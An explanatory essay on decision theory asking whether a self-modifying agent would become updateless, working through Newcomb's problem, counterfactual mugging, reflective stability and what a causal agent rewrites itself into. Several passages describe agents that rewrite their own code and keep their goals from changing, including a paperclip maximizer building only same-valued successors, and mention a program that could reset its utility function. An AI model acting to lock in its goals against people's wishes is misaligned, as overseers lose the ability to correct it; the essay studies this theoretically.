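# Would a self-modifying agent become updateless? The argument from reflective stability

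## Acts, policies and stability under self-modification

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Decision theorists mostly take the agent's way of choosing for granted and ask what the agent should do. A computer program capable of *self-modification*, which means editing its own code or building a successor to act in its place, would also have to choose how to make decisions. Such an agent may conclude, using its current way of choosing, that it would do better with a different one.

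One suggestion is that such an agent would become *updateless*. It would adopt the rule of conduct that looked best when it rewrote itself, and keep to that rule regardless of what it observed afterwards. Much of the work on this comes from AI safety researchers. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study which properties an agent would have no motive to remove from its later selves, because a safeguard is worth little if the system has a motive to remove it.

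It is easier to see why someone might expect an agent to become updateless if we start with an agent that cannot modify itself and has only one choice to make.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

An agent's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If dollars stand in for utility, as in most examples in this field, a bet that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 10.

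The difficulty lies in choosing the probabilities used to weight the outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun not studying, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat her chance of passing as fixed. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Let passing be worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She needs the probability of each outcome *given the act*, a phrase that philosophers read in two ways.

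In *evidential decision theory* (EDT) it means ordinary conditional probability: how likely the outcome would be if the agent learned that it was going to perform the act. An EDT agent picks the act with the highest expected utility under these probabilities. In *causal decision theory* (CDT) only the act's effects count. A CDT agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes, holds everything else fixed, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Both theories give the student the same answer, since studying is evidence that she will pass only because it helps her pass.

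*Newcomb's problem* separates the two. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and it has been the standard test case since the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote about it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor whose earlier predictions were right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, leaves it empty otherwise, and then departs.

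| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box because it treats its choice as evidence about what is in box B. Given that it takes only box B, the box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A CDT agent takes both because its choice cannot change what is in box B. It gives the box a fixed probability *q* of being full, so it values one box at $1,000,000*q* and both at $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

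Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. The textbook gives the usual reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. It also describes a friend who can see into box B and will signal which choice pays more. She will signal "both" whatever she sees, and an EDT agent takes one box despite knowing this.

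EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the textbook's numbers, smoking adds 1 to an agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 0.8 if the agent smokes and 0.2 if it does not. Because EDT treats the choice as evidence about cancer, it values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so an EDT agent gives up a pleasure that it knows is harmless. The argument about self-modification can leave this dispute open, because it starts from what each kind of agent would want for its future by its own standards.

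The predictor's record does point to *logical dependence*, in which the outputs of the same algorithm must match although neither causes the other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two copies of one deterministic program that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other without communicating. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a copy that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other copy cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, and defects. But one program with one input cannot return two different outputs, so the only possible payoffs are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this dependence to two working calculators, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 however far apart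 they are. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the color of the other. A predictor who reasons from an accurate model of an agent is like the second calculator doing the same sum.

### Policies and counterfactual mugging

An agent that will observe something before it acts can choose a *policy* in advance, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. "Take the umbrella if it is raining and leave it at home if it is dry" is a policy. With two possible observations and two acts available after each, there are four possible policies.

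Usually it makes no difference whether an agent picks a policy in advance or waits and picks an act. For example, the best policy for carrying an umbrella is to do whatever would look best once the agent has seen the day's weather. As Soares and Fallenstein remark, taking one's observations into account is usually the best policy. The two ways of choosing can lead to different acts when what the agent would do in one situation affects what it gets in another.

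The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and pays it $1,000 if it would have handed over the $100 and nothing if it would have refused. The agent understands all of this. (Nesov had the prize at $10,000 and the sides of the coin the other way round; the amounts do not matter as long as the prize is bigger than the price.)

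The agent has a choice to make only on heads, so there are two policies to compare, and before the toss the comparison is easy:

- pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450
- refuse if asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Both CDT and EDT agents would commit to paying before the toss if they could. A CDT agent would do so because the commitment causes Omega to predict payment, and an EDT agent would do so because the commitment is evidence that Omega will predict payment. Either would pay any amount below $450 for the chance to commit.

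Now suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. CDT and EDT agents both refuse. The CDT agent refuses because paying would not turn the coin over or produce the $1,000, and would only cause it to lose $100. The EDT agent refuses because it already knows the coin landed heads, so paying would be evidence only that it will be $100 poorer.

The EDT agent refuses to pay here, although it gives up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, because it already knows that the coin landed heads. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see into box B, so its choice is evidence about the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a variant, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. There, an EDT agent that sees a full box B takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what they contain. Paying in counterfactual mugging would likewise give the agent no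 further evidence about the coin.

Demski and colleagues use the term *updateful* for agents that refuse to pay. An updateful agent chooses each act using the beliefs it holds after its latest observation. Once it has seen heads, it gives heads a probability of 1, so it ignores the tails payoff and compares −$100 with $0. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best according to a fixed *prior*, the beliefs it held at a particular moment, and then does what that policy says for the observation it has received. If its prior dates from before the toss, heads keeps a weight of ½, the comparison is still $450 against $0, and the agent hands over $100 even though it knows the coin came up heads.

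In symbols, let *u* be utility and E the expected value. An updateful EDT agent that has observed *o* takes the act *a* with the highest

E(*u* | *o*, *a*).

An updateless agent that evaluates policies in the same evidential way finds the policy π with the highest

E<sub>prior</sub>(*u* | π)

and then performs π(*o*), the act that π assigns to *o*. The observation is missing from the formula by which this agent ranks policies, and comes in only when the agent looks up what to do.

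The word "updateless" can mislead. An updateless agent still takes its umbrella when it sees rain, because the best policy includes doing so. It may also believe everything it sees, but it does not use what it has seen to rank the policies again. Which policy is best also depends heavily on the prior. If the agent had fixed its prior a minute after the toss, when it already knew about heads, the best policy by that prior would be to keep the $100.

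Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and that must choose an output. In this picture, the source code is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, and only the data differ. It is therefore natural to ask which policy the code should follow, meaning what it should return for each possible string of data.

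The same problem arises without a perfect predictor, in a card game that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low, and she would rather Bob did not find out when it is High. Showing him a Low card seems to benefit her, but if she always does so, he can infer that any card she hides is High. To keep a High card secret she must also hide a Low one, so when she draws Low she gives up an advantage in her actual situation for the sake of one she is not in. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. It also points out that updateless choice is limited because the agent's earlier self must be able to foresee every situation. Real agents keep thinking of new possibilities, and an earlier self that had never thought of a situation could hardly have decided what to do in it.

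Nesov describes an ordinary way for an updateful agent with advance notice to collect its $450. The agent signs a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if Omega asks for payment and it refuses. If the coin lands heads, paying costs the agent $100 and refusing costs it $1,000, so it pays without any change in how it reasons. This is *precommitment*, an earlier step that settles what the agent will do later, whatever it would then prefer. An agent that could rewrite its own code would need neither the third party nor the penalty. In Nesov's version of the game, however, the agent first hears about it after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign such a contract.

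### Consistency over time and under self-modification

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its later self carries out what its earlier self judged best for that situation. The usual examples of failure involve impatience. The wiki page *updateless decision theory* uses a model of human behaviour in which people discount rewards in proportion to the delay. Suppose a person values a reward at its amount divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. Offered $100 in 52 weeks or $150 in 53, this person values the first at about 1.9 and the second at about 2.8, and so plans to wait for the $150. Fifty-one weeks later, the rewards are one and two weeks away and their values are 100 and 75, so the person takes the $100.

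That person's preferences change over time. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values money the same before and after the toss, and only its beliefs change. That change is enough to make its earlier and later selves disagree: the earlier self judges it best to pay on heads, and the later self refuses. CDT and EDT agents are therefore both dynamically inconsistent in this problem. An updateless agent is dynamically consistent here as long as its prior matches the earlier self's beliefs, because both selves then rank the policies using the same probabilities.

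Self-modification requires a broader concept, *reflective consistency*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of keeping its decision procedure when it is free to change it. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) defines reflective inconsistency as wishing that one had a different decision algorithm. According to Yudkowsky, every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes that its future algorithm would decide differently.

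Newcomb's problem shows why the broader idea is useful. Take a CDT agent that expects to meet the predictor tomorrow and can edit its code today. If it rewrites itself to take only box B, the rewrite will cause the predictor to fill the box. The agent therefore expects about $1,000,000 from the change and about $1,000 from staying as it is, so by its own causal standards it should change. A causal decision theorist can deny that this is dynamic inconsistency, because the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both today and tomorrow, and rewriting the code today has effects that taking one box tomorrow does not. Yudkowsky acknowledges that reply, but the agent is still reflectively inconsistent because it would rather have a different algorithm.

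An agent may want to replace its algorithm even when the algorithm is a good one. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that can read an agent's thoughts and threatens to kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. Picking the right box for some other reason will not save her. An agent that maximizes expected utility would gladly rewrite itself to alphabetize on this one occasion, and it is hard to see why that should count against maximizing expected utility. The literature therefore mostly considers *fair problems*, whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it reasons. Counterfactual mugging is fair, since Omega rewards any agent that would pay, whatever its reasons.

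A reflectively consistent agent may still be willing to turn into something very different. A *satisficer* is an agent that is content with any option whose expected utility reaches some target. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. If it designs its own successor, it approves of another satisficer with the same target, because that successor would meet the target. It is therefore reflectively consistent. But it also approves of a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, because that machine would also be expected to produce at least nine.

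The stronger property is *reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when free to change itself, it installs only procedures that match its current one in that respect. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* uses the satisficer to separate this property from the weaker one, and contrasts it with an agent that values only paperclips. That agent builds only successors with the same values, because it judges that any others would waste resources. The example also shows that stability is not always desirable, since everyone else might prefer that the paperclip maximizer change its values.

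The words "in some respect" matter because an agent can be stable in one way and unstable in another. A CDT agent that cares only about paperclips, and expects to meet a predictor who rewards it with paperclips, will change its decision procedure but keep its goal. Stability is more informative than consistency for predicting what a self-modifying agent will become. A reflectively consistent agent might stay as it is, whereas a reflectively stable agent will keep the property in question through every rewrite it chooses to make.

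The *son of X* is the procedure that an agent following decision theory X would rewrite itself into. The CDT agent in the example above, which edits its code the day before it meets the predictor, becomes son of CDT, which takes one box. Son of CDT need not be EDT or any other theory that already has a name. The label doesn't specify how the procedure behaves in other problems, so someone has to work that out from what the parent would have wanted. CDT and EDT agents could well have different sons, since each parent chooses by its own standards. But according to the argument that a self-modifying agent becomes updateless, the son acts on the policy that looked best at the *moment of modification*, whichever theory the parent follows. This is the time at which the agent first can, and does, rewrite its decision procedure.

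## The argument that a self-modifying agent becomes updateless

The idea that a decision theory might favour its own replacement predates research on self-modifying programs. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that someone facing a series of decisions could first choose which decision theory to use for them, and that this choice is a decision problem like any other. He called a theory *self-recommending* if someone who used it to make this first choice would choose that same theory.

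Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns Skyrms's remark into a test. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A theory passes, for an agent with given beliefs and utilities, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the agent ranks highest by that theory. EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Its followers take both boxes whatever they see, the predictor foresees this, and they usually get only the thousand dollars. Before the boxes appear, an evidential agent would rank always taking only box B far higher, because agents who follow that strategy usually get a million.

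To act on such a ranking, an agent would have to *bind* itself, that is, fix its later acts irrevocably. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) asked what an agent could gain from this ability. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within an hour. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, which matters to her far more. Taking one more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking this one. If she follows CDT and believes that her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, she takes every piece and is expelled. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she could eat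 nearly the whole apple and stay. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, came to a similar view by dividing Newcomb's problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered the information for its prediction, the agent can still influence what goes into box B and should commit to taking only that box. After that, Burgess thinks, the rational choice is to take both boxes.

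The updateless agent that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 does not need to bind itself, since it chooses by policy from the beginning. In 2010, Yudkowsky considered agents that start out differently but can edit their own source code. Such an agent can compare keeping its code with rewriting it, just as it compares any other acts. Yudkowsky knew of no formal method for computing the expected utility of one abstract decision algorithm relative to another, so he compared algorithms one problem at a time. Policies are easier to compare because, given a problem and a set of beliefs, each policy has a definite expected utility, regardless of how the agent arrived at that policy.

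### The premises and the conclusion

The argument is about an agent that has reached its moment of modification. It has five premises.

1. The agent judges possible rewrites by the utilities and beliefs it has at that moment.
2. It foresees the problem, so it knows which situations it may meet and what each policy would lead to in them.
3. It can install any policy, including the one it would follow if it left itself alone.
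4. Rewriting costs nothing and works, so the later self does what the installed policy prescribes.
5. The problem is fair, so only what the agent does or would do affects its payoffs.

Let V(π) be the expected utility of installing policy π, according to the agent's beliefs at the moment of modification. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the policy that the agent would follow if it left itself alone. Even an agent that decides each act as it comes has a policy in this sense, because there is some act that it would perform after each possible observation. As the problem is fair, it makes no difference whether the agent performs those acts because of its old way of reasoning or because it has installed π<sub>0</sub>. Now let π\* be the policy with the highest V. Since π<sub>0</sub> is one of the candidates,

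V(π\*) ≥ V(π<sub>0</sub>).

The agent therefore expects to lose nothing by installing π\*, and it will install π\* if it expects π\* to do strictly better. From then on, it does whatever π\* prescribes for the observation it has received. It chose π\* using the beliefs it held when it modified itself, and it does not reconsider that choice after later observations. It is now an updateless agent with those earlier beliefs as its prior.

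The derivation works for agents with different decision theories because each agent calculates V in its own way. A causal agent counts only what installing a policy would cause, and an evidential agent counts what installing it would indicate, so the two may install different policies. For instance, a causal agent that rewrites itself after being copied still installs a policy of defecting against the copy, as Soares and Fallenstein point out. More generally, according to one reply in the discussion of Soares's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014), an agent must use its current theory to predict which changes would be improvements, so agents that start from different theories need not end up alike.

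The derivation also does not settle whether it is rational to act updatelessly. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that failing to be self-recommending counts against a theory, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues think that a perfectly rational agent may be unable to bind itself.

### When a rewrite is worth making

The inequality gives the agent no reason to change if the two sides are equal. To see when they differ, call each way that things might stand when the agent comes to act a *branch*, whether or not the agent can tell which branch it is in. The expected utility of a policy is then a sum over branches:

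V(π) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(b | π) × U(b, π)

Here P(b | π) is the probability of branch b if the agent installs π, and U(b, π) is the utility it would then expect in that branch.

Suppose first that the branches are independent. The probability of each branch is the same whichever policy the agent installs, and the utility in a branch depends only on the act that the agent performs there. If o<sub>b</sub> is what the agent observes in branch b, the sum becomes

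V(π) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(b) × U(b, π(o<sub>b</sub>)).

Each act now appears only in the terms for the branches where the agent performs it. The agent can therefore maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately. An updateful agent will do this anyway after making each observation, so π<sub>0</sub> is already as good as π\* and the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

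This result assumes that the later self will weigh the branches as the earlier self would want it to, given the same observation, but it might not. Meacham mentions an agent that knows a coin has landed heads and knows it will forget this before it can bet. That agent would like to install "bet on heads" now, but only because it will forget the result. An evidential agent can also violate the assumption, because it treats its own act as further evidence about which branch it is in.

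Apart from such cases, and puzzles like Eve's with infinitely many choices, a rewrite is worth something only if what the agent would do in one branch changes the payoff or the probability of another. (An act's ordinary effects on later events do not count, since an updateful agent already takes them into account.)

In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does in one branch changes its payoff in the other. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before the toss. If it installs a policy of paying instead of refusing, it loses $100 on heads but gains $1,000 on tails, because on tails Omega works out what the agent's new code would have done on heads. Each side has a probability of ½, so the rewrite is worth the $450 calculated earlier.

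An agent that looked for the best act in each branch separately would miss this, because the tails term also depends on its act on heads. The agent doesn't have to think the coin is fair, either. If it gives tails a probability *p*, paying is the better policy whenever 1,000*p* > 100(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/11.

In a two-player game that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, an act can change a branch's probability. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column sees this move and then either shares or grabs. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

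| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by grabbing, whatever Row has done. Row knows this and plays safe, so each gets 2. Now suppose Column can rewrite itself before the game and Row can read the result. Column installs the policy "share if Row trusts, grab if Row plays safe". Row then expects 4 from trusting and 2 from playing safe, so Row trusts and Column gets 3. Once Row has trusted, Column gets one unit less by sharing than it would by grabbing, but Row trusts only because Column's policy is to share.

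Newcomb's problem works the same way, except that the agent cannot see which branch it is in. A causal agent can make box B much more likely to be full by modifying itself to one-box before the predictor examines it.

One mathematical result seems at first to point the other way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action combines an act on the world with a choice of the policy that will pick its next action. The paper shows that self-modification is harmless if the agent predicts how its rewritten self will behave and judges the results by its current utility function. At every step the agent actually reaches, the policy then in force picks an act that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have picked.

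The proof requires the agent to give every possible observation a nonzero probability. A successor that would act badly after even one observation therefore has lower expected utility than one that would not, so the agent does not choose it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed earlier that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain never rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that any resulting rewrites are harmless.

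Everitt and colleagues conclude that the original policy is already the best, but they assume that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself. That is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent, but it excludes Omega, Newcomb's predictor and a Row who reads Column's code. Without such observers, what the agent would have done in another branch has no effect on the branch it is in. The best updateless policy then prescribes the same acts as updateful choice, so the agent gains nothing by becoming updateless.

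### Why the later self does not change back

Suppose the agent has installed a policy of paying, and the coin lands heads. The agent can still edit its own code, so it may seem that it should change itself back and keep the $100.

An agent using the old rule would change back on heads, since it would give heads a probability of 1 and expect to save $100 by refusing to pay. But the rewrite replaced that rule. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a policy chooses the agent's next policy as well as its outward act, so a complete policy must either prescribe or rule out changing back after each observation. The agent therefore settled the matter before the toss. At that time, a policy of changing back on heads and then refusing had an expected value of $0, because Omega pays nothing to an agent that would end up refusing by whatever route. A policy of paying without changing back had an expected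 value of $450, so the agent installed that policy and follows it on heads.

The result is different if the agent installs a single act and keeps its old rule for everything else. Suppose it adds the instruction "on heads, pay $100" and otherwise continues to maximize expected utility by its latest beliefs. After heads, it can delete the instruction, which by those beliefs saves it $100. It therefore does so, and Omega, who predicts perfectly, would have foreseen this.

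| What the agent installs before the toss | On heads | On tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Gets $0 | $0 |
| An instruction to pay, which the old rule can edit | Deletes it and refuses | Gets $0 | $0 |
| A complete policy that also covers later rewrites | Pays $100 | Gets $1,000 | $450 |

Arntzenius and colleagues find the same weakness in any plan that Eve can revoke. She may declare that she will stop after a million pieces, but once she has eaten them, she has as much reason to take the next piece as she had to take the first.

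Yudkowsky gives the example of a causal agent rewritten to choose acts by their causal consequences "unless faced with Newcomb's Problem", when it takes only box B. If this exception covers only the choice between boxes, the agent still uses the causal rule to decide whether to keep it. After the predictor has left, that rule would favor deleting the exception to gain $1,000. The exception must therefore also cover edits to itself.

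Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". One is an extra act that takes the agent straight to the outcome some strategy would have produced. The other is the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower does not help an agent that still follows its old theory, because the agent can carry out a plan the theory forbids only by ceasing to follow the theory. Self-modification resembles the extra act, because after the rewrite the agent makes no more decisions of the old kind.

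The agent's rewrite of itself must also last. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny chance of lapsing would ruin Eve. If she resolves to refuse all later pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each one, she is practically certain to accept infinitely many. An agent with a finite future can tolerate some risk, but the risk adds up. If an installed policy has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failing on any given day, its chance of lasting ten thousand days is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A predictor who knew this would be less inclined to reward the agent for having installed the policy.

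### Adopting a policy once or at every moment

People sometimes summarize the argument as the claim that a self-modifying agent would, at every moment, adopt the policy that looks best. This claim has two readings, and on one of them the agent is not updateless.

Becoming updateless could mean that the agent adopts a policy once and keeps it. The agent finds the policy π\* with the highest E<sub>m</sub>(*u* | π), where E<sub>m</sub> is the expected value under the beliefs it holds when it modifies itself. It then performs π\*(*o*) after any later observation *o*.

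Or it could mean that the agent chooses a policy every time it has to act. At each time *t*, it uses its current beliefs to find the policy π<sub>t</sub> with the highest E<sub>t</sub>(*u* | π), and does what that policy prescribes. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, this agent favours paying if the coin lands heads. After seeing heads, it ranks the policies again and refuses. So it behaves just like an updateful agent, even though it chooses between whole policies. To be updateless, it must also rank policies by a fixed prior.

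The premises support the conclusion that the agent adopts one policy and keeps it. They assume that the agent judges rewrites by its current beliefs. This is true when it first rewrites itself, but afterwards the installed policy determines which further rewrites it makes. The argument therefore cannot be repeated from the agent's later beliefs to show that it would install a different policy.

In the discussion of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, one participant remarks that an updateless agent cannot decide what to do in Newcomb's problem separately from what to do in counterfactual mugging, because somebody might reward a particular combination of the two choices. Strictly speaking, the agent has to choose its responses to all possible situations together. Another participant replies that in practice it may be enough to prove that the best overall policy prescribes a certain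 act in the current situation, and that the agent could ignore rewards for combinations if it expects them to be rare.

### Updating compared with a change of values

It can seem strange for an agent to keep ranking policies by probabilities it no longer believes, but a comparison with changes in values makes this easier to understand.

Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and only the products affect which policy comes out best. When an updateful agent sees heads, it sets the probability of tails to zero, so nothing that happens on tails affects its later choices. It would choose the same way if it still thought the two sides equally likely but had stopped caring about what happens on tails. Before the toss, the agent has the same reason to object to either change, since either would make its later self refuse to pay $100 on heads to get $1,000 on tails.

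An agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep its values from changing, like the agent that values only paperclips and builds only successors with the same values. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing program that finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function to always return 1. A program that judges the future by its current utility function does not use the bug, because after the reset it would have no reason to win at chess. The agent in counterfactual mugging protects the weight it gives to tails for much the same reason.

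The comparison is limited because an agent usually wants its later self to learn but seldom wants it to acquire new values. An updateless rewrite keeps the advantage of learning and holds constant only the weights the agent uses to compare policies. It cannot restore weights the agent has already lost, such as the weight of tails once the agent has seen heads.

### Cases where the premises fail

The premises are fairly strong, and there are cases where each of them is false.

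Everitt and colleagues describe a *hedonistic* agent, which values each future situation by whatever utility function it will have then, rather than by its present one. Its best option is to install a function that gives everything the highest possible utility. If the chess program were hedonistic, it would use the bug. Afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, or it might not even care about that. A hedonistic agent would therefore rewrite itself, but the argument gives no reason to think that the result would be updateless.

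An agent's foresight can fail in more than one way. Everitt and colleagues also describe an *ignorant* agent, which plans as though its current policy would choose all its future acts, even after a rewrite. It is indifferent between changing its policy and leaving it alone, so it may damage itself by accident. An agent might instead understand rewriting but consider the problem too late. Yudkowsky notes that a causal agent which first considers Newcomb's problem while looking at box B will calculate that it should take both boxes. By then, a rewrite can no longer affect what the box contains.

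An agent might also know that predictors exist but not what they reward. The philosopher Schwarz discusses Newcomb's Revenge, a reversal of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor favours agents disposed to take two boxes. Suppose that the boxes are otherwise the same and that both kinds of predictor are perfect. The agent thinks it is equally likely to meet either kind, and it won't be able to tell which it has met. A policy of taking one box then has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $0 = $500,000, and a policy of taking both has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000. A causal agent would take both boxes anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

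Everitt and colleagues give a mathematical reason why no agent can have every policy available. In their model, a policy assigns an action to each possible history, and each action includes a choice of the next policy. If an action could include any policy, there would have to be more policies than there are, which is a contradiction. Actions therefore refer to policies by name, and the agent can install only policies that have names. If the names are computer programs, for example, it can install only policies that some program carries out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a best policy always exists in their setting and that we may assume it has a name.

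Eve's case raises a different difficulty, because she has no best policy. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and losing the Garden costs her 10. If she takes every piece, she gets 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the first ten gives her 1,023/1,024, and taking eleven gives her slightly more. Stopping after any finite number of pieces is better than what she would do unmodified, but worse than stopping one piece later. The argument still shows that she has reason to rewrite herself, but it doesn't determine where she should stop. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent discounts later rewards, so that two histories which agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Eve's utilities don't meet that condition, because whether she loses the Garden depends on the entire infinite sequence of her choices.

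Rewriting may also be expensive or unreliable. In counterfactual mugging, the agent will rewrite itself only if that costs less than $450. Reliability matters because an agent that attempts the best policy may fail to follow it, and end up worse off than if it had attempted a different one. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy would be to go and not drink, but because she doesn't expect to stick to it, she should stay at home. An agent that doubts its own rewrite has a similar reason to settle for a policy it can be sure of carrying out.

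Even a rewrite that works perfectly may go unnoticed. In McClennen's game, suppose Row reads Column's new code with probability *q*, and otherwise expects Column to grab and plays safe. If Column has installed the simple rule "always share", it gets 3 when Row reads the code and 1 when Row does not, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2*q*. This is better than the original 2 only if *q* is more than ½. The conditional policy "share if Row trusts, grab if Row plays safe" gives Column 3 when Row reads the code and 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2 + *q*. Installing it raises Column's expected payoff by *q*, so the gain shrinks to zero as Row becomes less likely to read the code.

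In an unfair problem, the agent can still leave itself unmodified, so its best option is at least as good as that. But the argument no longer shows what the agent will become. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who hates a certain kind of agent, checks at seven in the morning whether the agent is of that kind, and if so leaves box B empty whatever the agent would choose. If the predictor hated updateless agents, an agent that foresaw this would have a reason not to be updateless at seven.

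The unfairness can also come from the agent's own values. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no amount of money could persuade it to act as though its choice controlled what is already in the box. It could rewrite itself before the predictor's visit and knows this would make it richer, but it refuses. Yudkowsky counts this agent as reflectively consistent, but only trivially, because it assigns immense utility to reasoning in a particular way regardless of the results.

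## What a causal decision theorist rewrites itself into

A causal agent that doesn't value causal reasoning for its own sake uses it only to get what it wants, and will stop if it expects stopping to have better effects. Demski and colleagues count this reflective inconsistency against causal decision theory. It might also seem convenient for designers, because if the agent can recognize where its own procedure does badly, they could leave it to fix the procedure itself.

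Soares and Fallenstein reject the suggestion that a causal decision theorist would fix all its faults by rewriting itself. The agent does fix some of them, but it uses causal reasoning to judge which changes are improvements, so others remain.

### Rewriting before and after being copied

In the example, a CDT agent can rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2, somebody copies it. At time 3, the original and the copy can each rewrite themselves. At time 4, the two play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

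At time 1 there is only one program, and whatever the agent writes into it will end up in both players. If the agent installs cooperation, both players will cooperate and it will get 2. If it leaves itself alone, both players will be CDT agents, both will defect, and it will get 1. The rewrite causally affects the other player through the copying, so a CDT agent can take that effect into account. It therefore installs cooperation, and would give up anything less than one unit of utility to be able to do so.

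Suppose the agent did nothing at time 1. At time 3 there are two programs, and editing one has no effect on the other. With the other player's chance of cooperating fixed, cooperating has an expected payoff one unit lower than defecting, so the agent leaves its code unchanged. The other player does the same, and each gets 1.

| When the agent considers the rewrite | Value of installing cooperation | Value of staying a CDT agent | What it does |
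|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1, before copying | 2 | 1 | Installs cooperation |
| Time 3, after copying | 2*p* | 2*p* + 1 | Leaves its code alone |

At time 3, the agent would pay up to one unit to avoid the rewrite it would have bought at time 1. The rewrite at time 1 must therefore also govern the agent's decisions about later rewrites, or the agent would undo it at time 3.

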